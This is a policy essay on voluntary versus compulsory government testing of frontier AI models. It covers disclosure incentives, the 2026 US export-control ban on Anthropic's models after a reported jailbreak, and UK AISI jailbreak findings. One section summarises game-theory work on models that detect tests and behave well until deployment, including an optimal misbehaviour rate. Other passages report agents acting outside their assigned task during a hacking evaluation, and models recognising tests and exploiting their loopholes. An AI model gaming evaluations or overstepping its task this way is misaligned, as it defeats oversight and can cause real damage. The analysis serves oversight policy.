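Unraveling works only if customers are suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) examined whether people are. In their game, the sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when the guess was accurate, and senders earned more when it was high.

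A sender with a 5 should always show it. A receiver who sees nothing should therefore rule out 5, then 4, 3 and 2 by the same reasoning. If everyone thought this through, only a sender with a 1 would stay silent.

The senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, but many receivers were not suspicious enough when they saw nothing. On average, the senders correctly predicted the receivers' guesses, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions, so they were exploiting a real weakness in the receivers' reasoning.

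An example shows why this weakness matters. Suppose receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender shows no number. A sender with a 1 or a 2 then gains by staying silent, while one with a 3 or more gains by showing the number. The hidden numbers average 1.5, one point below the guess, so the receivers keep overestimating them.

The receivers lacked suspicion when they did not get repeated feedback. Players who learn the hidden number after each round can notice their mistake. People who use AI models seldom get such feedback, because a dangerous ability may cause no visible harm for a long time, and if it does cause harm, they may never learn whether the government had tested the model. Large customers and insurers have more reason than players in an experiment to think hard about silence, but they seldom get feedback either.

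### Silence when outsiders cannot see who submitted what

The American scheme meets few of the conditions for unraveling. If no government result for a model is public, the model may have passed, failed, fallen outside the scheme or never reached the testers. Dye's argument is especially strong here because silence has so many innocent explanations. A developer with a bad result can look the same as one whose good result was never published or one that submitted nothing.

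Milgrom's version of the argument requires that a buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Customers cannot check this for AI testing without a public list of tested models, and they often have no government report to compare with a developer's account. When readers cannot verify a claim, a developer with a good result also has less of an advantage over one that says only that it worked with the government.

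Companies' commitments suggest that pressure to disclose is uneven. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety policies on how far they promised to share evaluation results. The scores ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic's the highest. OpenAI and Microsoft each got 64%. Google DeepMind got 43%, because it aimed to inform the authorities about some dangerous results but did not commit to publishing results. These scores measure written promises, not what companies later published. Still, if companies reliably lost customers by not disclosing results, their promises should be more alike.

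Something like unraveling may have led developers to join. Outsiders can see which developers have signed agreements with CAISI, so Meta's absence stood out and it came under pressure to sign. Developers face no similar pressure over which models they hold back, because outsiders cannot see that choice. Companies may also have had other motives for joining, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Secrecy may still bring in more submissions. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on reviews that developers host, acknowledges that it also spares developers public pressure to deal with serious concerns. In the formula, secrecy could therefore raise coverage but lower action. If it led developers in the worked example to submit 8 of the 10 dangerous models instead of 5, but halved the share of flagged models they fixed, testing would stop 24% of dangerous models instead of 30%.

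### Limits that compulsory testing shares

If a law required developers to submit every model, and they obeyed it, customers would no longer have to guess what dangers an untested model might have. But testing could still stop only the dangerous models it detected. With a sensitivity of 30%, a compulsory scheme in which developers fixed every flagged model would stop 3 of the 10 dangerous models, the same number as the voluntary scheme in the worked example.

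A legal duty might make developers less open with testers, and the same arithmetic shows how much openness would have to be lost to outweigh the gain in coverage. Suppose a law raised coverage to 100% but developers still fixed only three-quarters of the flagged models. The law would do worse than the voluntary scheme only if lost cooperation cut sensitivity from 80% to below 40%. But if developers already submitted 9 of the 10 dangerous models voluntarily, any fall below 72% would be enough. The case for a legal duty is therefore much weaker if voluntary coverage is already high.

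Even if developers cooperate fully, a test can miss a danger that nobody thought to look for, and a test of hacking ability gives little information about biological weapons. A law could require developers to submit their models for more kinds of test, but it could not create tests that scientists have not yet developed.

A test is also weaker if the model can tell it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyzes this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. In a simple version, an AI system with harmful aims gets a payoff of 0 if the evaluator does not deploy it, and 1 if it is deployed and takes its preferred action. A system that recognizes the test can behave well until it is deployed and then take that action, so the test's sensitivity to this kind of danger is close to zero.

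The results are much better if the system cannot distinguish a test from real use, because it then has to behave the same way in both. Suppose that an evaluator runs nine tests, rejects the system if it misbehaves in any of them, and otherwise deploys it for a single task. If the system wants to misbehave in real use, its best strategy is to misbehave one time in ten. Even then, the probability that it passes all nine tests and misbehaves in real use is just under 4%. Realistic tests can therefore catch a harmful system and make misbehavior a poor strategy for it, whether or not the law requires them.

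A duty to disclose can create problems. Dranove and Jin cited theoretical work suggesting that a drug company might study side effects less if it had to publish everything it found. Likewise, an AI developer that had to hand over all its internal results might run fewer tests, which would leave government testers with less information about where to look. Dranove and Jin also warned that companies required to report on one aspect of quality may focus on it and neglect others, so a compulsory test of hacking ability might draw effort away from biological risks.

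## How access depends on goodwill, politics and pressure

Voluntary testing lasts only as long as developers offer models and the government has an office able and allowed to test them. In 2026 CAISI lost two directors within months. The US government also forced one developer to withdraw two models and asked another to delay a launch, which raised doubts about how voluntary the arrangement still was.

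### How either side can pull back

It is unclear how much notice a developer must give to end its agreement with CAISI or UK AISI, or what would happen to a test in progress. Under the executive order, a developer that never requests an assessment has nothing to withdraw from.

A company can usually limit government testing without formally ending its agreement. It can submit fewer models, submit them later or offer less access. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI.

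New promises can be similarly open to interpretation. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic offered the US government "expanded early access" to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It also promised computing power for the government's tests and staff to work alongside its evaluators. Anthropic did not say who would decide whether a model advances the frontier enough to qualify.

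The government wants more from developers than models to test. In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not allow unrestricted military use of its technology. Yet the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Anthropic was therefore the government's supplier, its testing partner and its opponent in a public dispute, and conflict in one role could easily affect the others.

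A government can also lose the capacity to test. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that CAISI has roughly 30 staff. An office that small can lose much of its expertise in a subject when two or three people leave.

### CAISI's changes of leadership

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Mitchell reported that Burns was still being onboarded and that a Commerce official said the department had decided to "move in a different direction". Burns's time at Anthropic is an obvious possible reason, but the department did not cite it.

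Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, but in April the department had introduced Fall simply as CAISI's "next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported on November 8 that the head of NIST was still doing both jobs.

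CAISI's staff may also have spent part of the spring unable to work. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 26), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, cited reports that the staff had been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic revealed Mythos's hacking abilities in April. They reportedly could not even communicate with other agencies. If so, the order had exceptions or had ended by late June, because Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested its new safeguards that month.

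The turnover did not stop CAISI from signing three agreements in May or testing safeguards in June, but it may still affect what testers are willing to report. The commerce secretary can fire CAISI's director at any time, as Rasser notes, including over an unwelcome finding. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House's closer involvement could lead officials to alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others expect it to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, leaving CAISI able to run more tests but less free to report bad news.

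### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Like the 5.1 versions that followed, they shared one underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and pass risky ones to an older, weaker model. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organizations that defend software and infrastructure.

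The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking them. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, although UK AISI made progress toward one in a brief testing window, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and that the government did not object. All of this comes from Anthropic's side, and it does not show how many of those hours were the government's or whether US officials also measured what the model could do without its safeguards.

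Two days after the launch, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. According to David Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused.

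At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring any foreign national from using either model without a license. The ban covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. The Decoder reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

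Officials gave several reasons for the ban, though Anthropic said the letter itself contained no details of the security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak gave users "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Better safeguards on Fable would have addressed Sacks's concern but not this one. A source quoted by The Decoder thought the government's relationship with Anthropic mattered more than the security risk, and said officials were bothered by a "lack of seriousness" in how the company had handled the release. Sacks denied that the ban was linked to the earlier disputes, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported.

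The technical dispute was about how much a jailbreak of Fable could achieve. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so someone could get past them and still obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic concluded that this had happened, because several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used known vulnerabilities and code with flaws they had inserted themselves (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*).

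This is good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have done with the same technique, which officials had reason to worry about. But the officials published no evidence that the technique could do more than those examples showed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban prevented serious harm.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked ordinary programming requests more often. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). DW reported that, in a separate letter,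 Lutnick listed steps Anthropic had agreed to take before the controls ended, including detecting and addressing security risks proactively.

Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers rated the safeguards highly on a product that the government had forced off the market. CAISI had reportedly been told to stop publishing by then, so the public has only the company's account of what the testers concluded.

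### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave access only to a small group of trusted partners. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and the government had asked for a limited preview first. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open access that day, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the company released the model broadly the next day.

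Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the government and OpenAI as having acted under pressure from the administration.

It is also uncertain whether the US government tested GPT-5.6 before the preview. Showing officials what a model can do could mean anything from a presentation to weeks of access. OpenAI's announcement attributed the limited launch to the government's request and did not mention a specific flaw. Officials may have found a problem, wanted time to patch important systems, or needed longer to decide.

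OpenAI's preview resembled the trusted-partner stage in the executive order, but it came before the White House finished the framework for that stage in August.

### The legal basis for the ban

The Commerce Department most likely relied on the rules on exports of sensitive goods and technology. Those rules let it send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought this basis was plausible but noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

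The main difficulty is that using a model may not count as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US counts as exporting it to that person's country. That rule plausibly covers a foreign Anthropic engineer who can copy the model's weights. But a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it would be "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release, partly because the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a provision on military intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, yet it restricted foreigners of every nationality.

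Commerce could reply that access may eventually transfer some of the technology, because a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might also count as controlled technology. That argument would support restricting particular answers more easily than banning all foreign use.

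Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the ban in court on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. According to Rasser, Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. This shows how the government can have leverage even with a weak legal case, because a developer loses customers on the first night of a ban and a court may take months to decide whether the ban was lawful.

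### Whether voluntary testing has become licensing

Adam Conner argues in an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, that the administration has created a licensing system in all but name. He sees it as the combined effect of several steps, which let the president influence what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them. In his view, the ban on Anthropic's models serves as an implicit threat to every other developer. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use the same powers to favor a company in which his family had invested. He offers no evidence that this has happened.

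Ball had reached a similar conclusion when Trump signed the order, ten days before the ban. Sacks had made much the same prediction in May to argue against the order, then defended the export controls in June. Ball also predicted, too pessimistically, that officials would refuse every request for a broad release until they had a safety standard, because they did not know what their own requirements were. The government lifted the controls on Fable four days after Ball's essay appeared and cleared GPT-5.6 eight days after that, almost a month before the White House announced that its framework was ready.

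Others thought the order was too weak. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), written before the ban, argued that a voluntary scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound" and so has no way to deal with a reckless developer or one that stops cooperating. The article argued that a binding duty was most workable for hacking, because testers can check fairly objectively whether a model exploits a vulnerability.

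Developers may also take part because they stand to benefit. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) suggests that leading companies could use the order's "trusted partner" arrangements to strengthen their position, since they would help design the rules for who gets early access. If so, large companies may prefer an informal system they can influence to a law that treats everyone alike.

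The administration says that testing remains voluntary, as the order states, and that it reluctantly imposed the ban because one company refused to fix a flaw. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If so, the ban was more like a product recall than a licensing requirement. The GPT-5.6 case fits this account less well, because officials intervened before the broad launch and OpenAI had not refused to fix anything.

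| | The order as written | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government intervenes | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, if the developer agrees | Three days after release | Before the broad release |
| How it restricts the model | It does not | A license requirement under export law | A request to the developer |
| What ends the restriction | Not applicable | New safeguards and commitments from Anthropic | Approval from the administration, for reasons not made public |

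These events look more like selective pressure than a general licensing system. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and there was no public sign that Meta had needed permission. Developers could still choose whether to submit a model for testing, but Anthropic and OpenAI had learned that the government might decide whether they could sell it.

The critics who called the order too weak were right about its text, but the government had stronger powers elsewhere. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had called voluntary oversight the ceiling of the administration's AI policy. Within three weeks the government went well beyond it, but made a hurried decision without a settled process, as they had feared.

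### What pressure does to assurance

Pressure can improve two terms in the formula for the share of dangerous models stopped. It may raise the coverage term, because a developer that fears a sudden ban has reason to show officials its models early. It may also raise the action term, because a developer is more likely to fix a flaw if it might lose the product otherwise. Anthropic trained its new classifier within weeks, although it thought the original flaw was minor.

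But pressure gives developers a motive to hide problems, which could lower sensitivity. A company that expects officials to use a worrying result against it may run fewer internal tests or stop volunteering versions with reduced safeguards. In the earlier worked example, voluntary testing stopped 30% of dangerous models. Suppose pressure raised coverage from 50% to 80% and action from 75% to 90%. If sensitivity stayed at 80%, testing would stop about 58% of dangerous models. If concealment cut sensitivity to 40%, testing would stop about 29%, slightly less than the original 30%.

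Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards and had reportedly announced the launch date in advance, but neither prevented the ban. A rival could conclude that cooperation offers little protection. Yet Anthropic responded by promising more access, faster notice of serious jailbreaks and a program for outsiders to report them. Those promises helped restore its relationship with the government, so we cannot tell from them how freely its engineers will share awkward results.

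The lack of a public standard makes the problem worse because companies cannot tell which flaws would lead to a ban, so even a minor one might seem worth concealing. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first because weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The scale would give officials and developers specific criteria to debate, though companies have an interest in making it lenient.

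Without a standard, government approval also means little to customers. If officials clear a model because its developer has made promises, or because a delay has become too costly, they might clear a dangerous model as readily as a safe one, and customers would learn nothing about the danger from the approval. They would learn no more from a ban imposed for political reasons.

Pressure on American developers can also push customers toward models that CAISI does not see before release. According to Lawfare, a loss of trust among users abroad outlasted the ban. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defense contractor Palantir encouraged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". If many customers follow that advice, CAISI could test every new model from the leading American companies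 and still see a smaller share of the models people use.

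## What voluntary access gains in expertise and trust

Before the disputes of 2026, developers and government testers had spent nearly two years learning to work together. Defenders of voluntary testing think a legal duty could not have produced the same results. They argue that testers learn by working on real, unreleased models; that developers share more when nobody can use the findings against them; that joint work fixes flaws quickly; and that a law written before the science is ready would lock in the wrong tests.

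These claims have different supporters. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two reasons for the work: to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic make the claim about fixing flaws, citing their own products. The Business Software Alliance comes closest to the claim that a law would be premature. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, it favored voluntary cooperation through CAISI but did not rule out a legal duty.

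The most important claim for comparing voluntary testing with a legal duty is that developers share more when testing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic only imply this. They describe how much they shared and stress that the work was voluntary, but neither says it would have shared less under a law.

### The joint work of 2025

On September 12, 2025, both companies published accounts of their work with the two governments. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the product was built, and the team later tested the released version. It found two flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both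 within one business day of hearing about them.

UK AISI tested the safeguards against using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. The testing began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with reduced safeguards, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced its policies, and how it trained its classifiers.

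Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case. The company gave both bodies several versions of its classifiers, along with models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them, but it redesigned the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would have left related weaknesses in place.

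The governments added little to these accounts. NIST's three-paragraph *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 25, 2025) confirms that CAISI helped the companies find security issues, then refers readers to the companies' posts for the improvements that followed. UK AISI's post does the same and adds that its evaluations benefited from in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details.

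The public therefore knows the details of these successes only from the companies that gain from them. The government posts provide some confirmation, since either agency would probably have objected to a false account of its own work. But nobody published a list of reported flaws that the companies left unfixed, so readers can't work out what share they fixed.

### How fast developers fix flaws

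The claim that joint work fixes flaws quickly is based mainly on the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to fix the flaws UK AISI reported, and Anthropic gives no repair times at all. Redesigning the safeguards presumably took much longer than a day.

The ChatGPT Agent flaws were also the kind that companies fix quickly no matter who reports them. They threatened paying customers, leaving them open would have embarrassed OpenAI, and fixing them evidently did not require retraining a model. Software companies often repair such flaws within days when an independent researcher reports them, without any government agreement. CAISI's early access may well have helped it find the flaws sooner, but it is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI fixed them so fast.

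Coercion can also produce quick repairs. Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks in June 2026, while export controls kept its models off the market. The two repairs differ too much to compare their speed fairly, but they show that a developer can work quickly with a government it trusts and also with one that has just shut down its product.

Whether joint work strengthened safeguards over time matters more than how fast it fixed particular flaws. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thinks the biological safeguards became substantially stronger during the collaboration. By the end, developing an attack that worked across the whole system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

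UK AISI's public findings are consistent with this but more cautious. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though its experts needed more time than before for some models and kinds of request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this "huge strides". Some of the improvement probably came from sources other than government testing. OpenAI counts more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biological safeguards across three campaigns, and it also worked with private testers. Nobody has compared safeguards that government testers helped to improve with similar ones they never saw.

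### What testers learn, and from whom

The evidence that testers learn from this work is stronger. CAISI's team at first thought that attackers could not use the ChatGPT Agent flaws. After further analysis, it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. This required knowledge of both ordinary computer security and AI agents. Few people have both, and a team that has worked through one such case is likely to recognize the next one sooner.

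Developers learn from officials as well. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that helps the company spot people trying to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. A company can't easily hire people who know which nuclear questions are dangerous and are free to say so. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it.

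Testers can do most of this learning whether companies offer access to their models or a law requires it. A law that covered every leading developer would give testers more models to learn from than agreements with a few. Testers can also learn from models that anyone can download, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. But voluntary access can start sooner. The first American agreements date from August 2024, almost two years before the European Union could enforce its own rules on AI models. Officials who spent that time testing models would be better prepared to run a compulsory scheme.

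That head start lasts only if the experts stay. CAISI has about 30 staff and lost two directors in 2026, and a law could at least give such an office a permanent role and budget. OpenAI seems to agree. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for federal legislation that would strengthen CAISI and have the national government lead testing of the most advanced systems. OpenAI has its own reasons to want a single federal regime, because it would otherwise have to follow a growing number of state laws, but it is also one of the two companies with the longest experience of voluntary testing, and it does not treat the current arrangement as the best permanent one.

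### Trust after bad news

Trust between a developer and a tester is easy to maintain when flaws take little work to fix. A finding that forced the company to retrain a model for months or cancel a launch would test that trust more, but no such case is public.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long hacking tasks, apparently without making it less capable. Before launching the model in July 2026, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

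OpenAI released the model anyway. It had an argument for doing so, since the testers had information that real attackers lack, and other safeguards, such as account bans, may stop someone who gets past the first ones. OpenAI also published UK AISI's unflattering conclusion, which it was free to leave out. Its relationship with UK AISI survived, but there is no public sign that the conclusion changed when or how OpenAI released the model. The relationship might have been harder to preserve if UK AISI had been able to stop the launch.

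A few weeks later, a mistake in testing strained trust in a different way. In the hacking evaluation where AI agents acted outside their assigned task, UK AISI had told the agents which practice networks to attack but not how they were allowed to use the internet, and had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. It noticed the problem on July 28 and contained it within about an hour. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 and the rest involved another developer's models.

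UK AISI told OpenAI on August 3, six days after it noticed the problem. OpenAI published its account the next day, thanked UK AISI and said it looked forward to further work. But it also announced a review of its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards. The review is reasonable, since a hacking model with fewer safeguards can do real damage if it escapes a test. It also shows that one mistake by a tester can put at risk the access that makes voluntary testing most useful.

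Anthropic became more cautious as well. According to eWeek, it acknowledged in August that failures in security controls and in a model's behavior had contributed to an episode in UK AISI's testing, and it paused some outside hacking evaluations. It then released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first, for reasons that are not public. Anthropic may have lost confidence in the test setup, or may have been responding to the US government's request that developers stop sharing new models with the institute. If the law had required Anthropic to share the model, the company could still have asked for better security, but it could not simply have withheld the model.

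### Testers who need to be invited back

A tester that depends on a developer for access to its next model has reason to go easy on the current one, even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose an official must decide whether to call a flaw serious or moderate, and knows that the company will have another model ready in three months. Calling it moderate is defensible, keeps relations friendly and might let the tester do more good later. If officials make a hundred such choices, their reports could become noticeably softer without any official being dishonest.

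Testers and developers also have ties beyond the tests. According to Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the two companies support UK AISI's Alignment Project, a research program on keeping advanced AI reliable and under control. Anthropic has promised computing power for the US government's tests. These contributions may be useful, and public bodies with small budgets have good reason to accept them. But an institute that relies on a company for both models and research support has more to lose from a dispute with it.

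The public evidence does not show that UK AISI has become lenient. The institute reported breaking GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards in every round and disclosed its own mistake in August. However, outsiders see only the judgments that a tester or developer published, and leniency would be most likely in the unpublished ones.

Besides UK AISI, four private organizations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards, starting on June 3. OpenAI wrote that it had dealt with all of the private testers' findings before launch, whereas UK AISI warned that more jailbreaks were likely. This limited evidence suggests that the government tester was at least as tough as the private ones, which depend on OpenAI for business as well as access.

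This makes UK AISI's absence from a later round of testing more important. The section on jailbreak testing in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes work by OpenAI, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and four private groups, but none by UK AISI. The four private groups found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The model seems harder to trick than GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's own tests, it refused 91.5% of a set of deceptive hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6. But UK AISI, which had broken through in every earlier round, does not appear to have tried to jailbreak it. UK AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests at the time, so OpenAI may have had no chance to include it.

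A legal right of access would remove officials' fear of not being invited back, but they might still be lenient because they hope to work for the companies later or want to avoid a fight with powerful firms.

### Legal powers in the European Union

The European Union is a test of whether legal powers destroy cooperation. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm from those models. Developers must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, when they know they are developing such a model. If developers comply, the Commission, unlike CAISI, has a list of models that doesn't depend on which ones they choose to submit.

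The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how they escalate. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the office's scientific panel warns of a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must provide access. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

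These powers were designed to work alongside dialogue. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and says they will continue and perhaps intensify. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue before it demands access or orders changes. If a developer then offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph adds that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice can expect more trust and fewer requests for information than those that do not.

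The office began using its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, described supervision before August as "very cooperative". In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how each company had changed its practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

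By late November, there had been no public report of the AI Office using its power to evaluate a model without the developer's agreement. Uuk reports that three civil society groups wrote to EU leaders urging them to go beyond requests for information. The groups pointed out that the most demanding duties still rely on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

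The EU's experience therefore shows that compulsory powers and friendly discussion can coexist, at least on paper and in the first few months. It does not yet show that such powers produce the detailed technical work that CAISI and UK AISI did in 2025. It is also unclear whether developers cooperated before August 2026 out of goodwill or because they wanted a good relationship with a body they knew would soon be able to fine them.

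Expertise may be a bigger obstacle for the EU than trust. Christoph describes the team that oversees the most advanced models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, had recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030. The AI Office has also sought advice from outside experts on how to conduct embedded evaluations of these models (European Commission's *Call for participants*). The EU has the legal right to examine a model but is still building the teams that could do it well. Britain already has such a team but lacks the legal right, and expertise and legal access are not good substitutes for each other.

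### How bank examiners keep confidences

Bank supervision has combined legal powers with confidential discussion for much longer. American banks must open their books to government examiners, who normally conduct a full examination every 12 to 18 months, and obstructing an examination is a crime. But examiners send their concerns to the bank in confidence and give it a rating that it generally may not disclose.

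The law also encourages openness by letting a bank give examiners a document protected by attorney-client privilege without losing that protection against other people. Without this rule, the bank's lawyers might advise it to withhold a frank memo about bad loans, because sharing the memo could allow someone suing the bank to demand it too. Examiners can still require the bank to fix the problem the memo describes.

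Bank supervision seriously challenges the claim that only voluntary access can produce frank discussion. Banks must take part, yet supervisors can see internal reports, ask managers about them and return the following year. Confidentiality explains much of the frankness that defenders of voluntary testing attribute to consent.

Confidential supervision can also be too gentle. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had failed to make the bank fix its problems quickly enough. These supervisors had legal access and strong powers, so the habit of giving a familiar company more time can arise in mandatory schemes as well as voluntary ones. Because the findings were confidential, depositors could not see them.

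The comparison with bank supervision has limits. A bank needs government permission to operate and benefits from government deposit insurance, which give it strong reasons to cooperate with its supervisors. Bankers and examiners also share established ways of measuring loans, capital and losses. AI developers and testers often disagree about how to measure a danger, so engineers may have to explain far more than a bank's accountants do.

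### Tests that go out of date

Good evidence supports the claim that an early law would fix the wrong tests in place. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work. It also found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models had become more likely to recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them.

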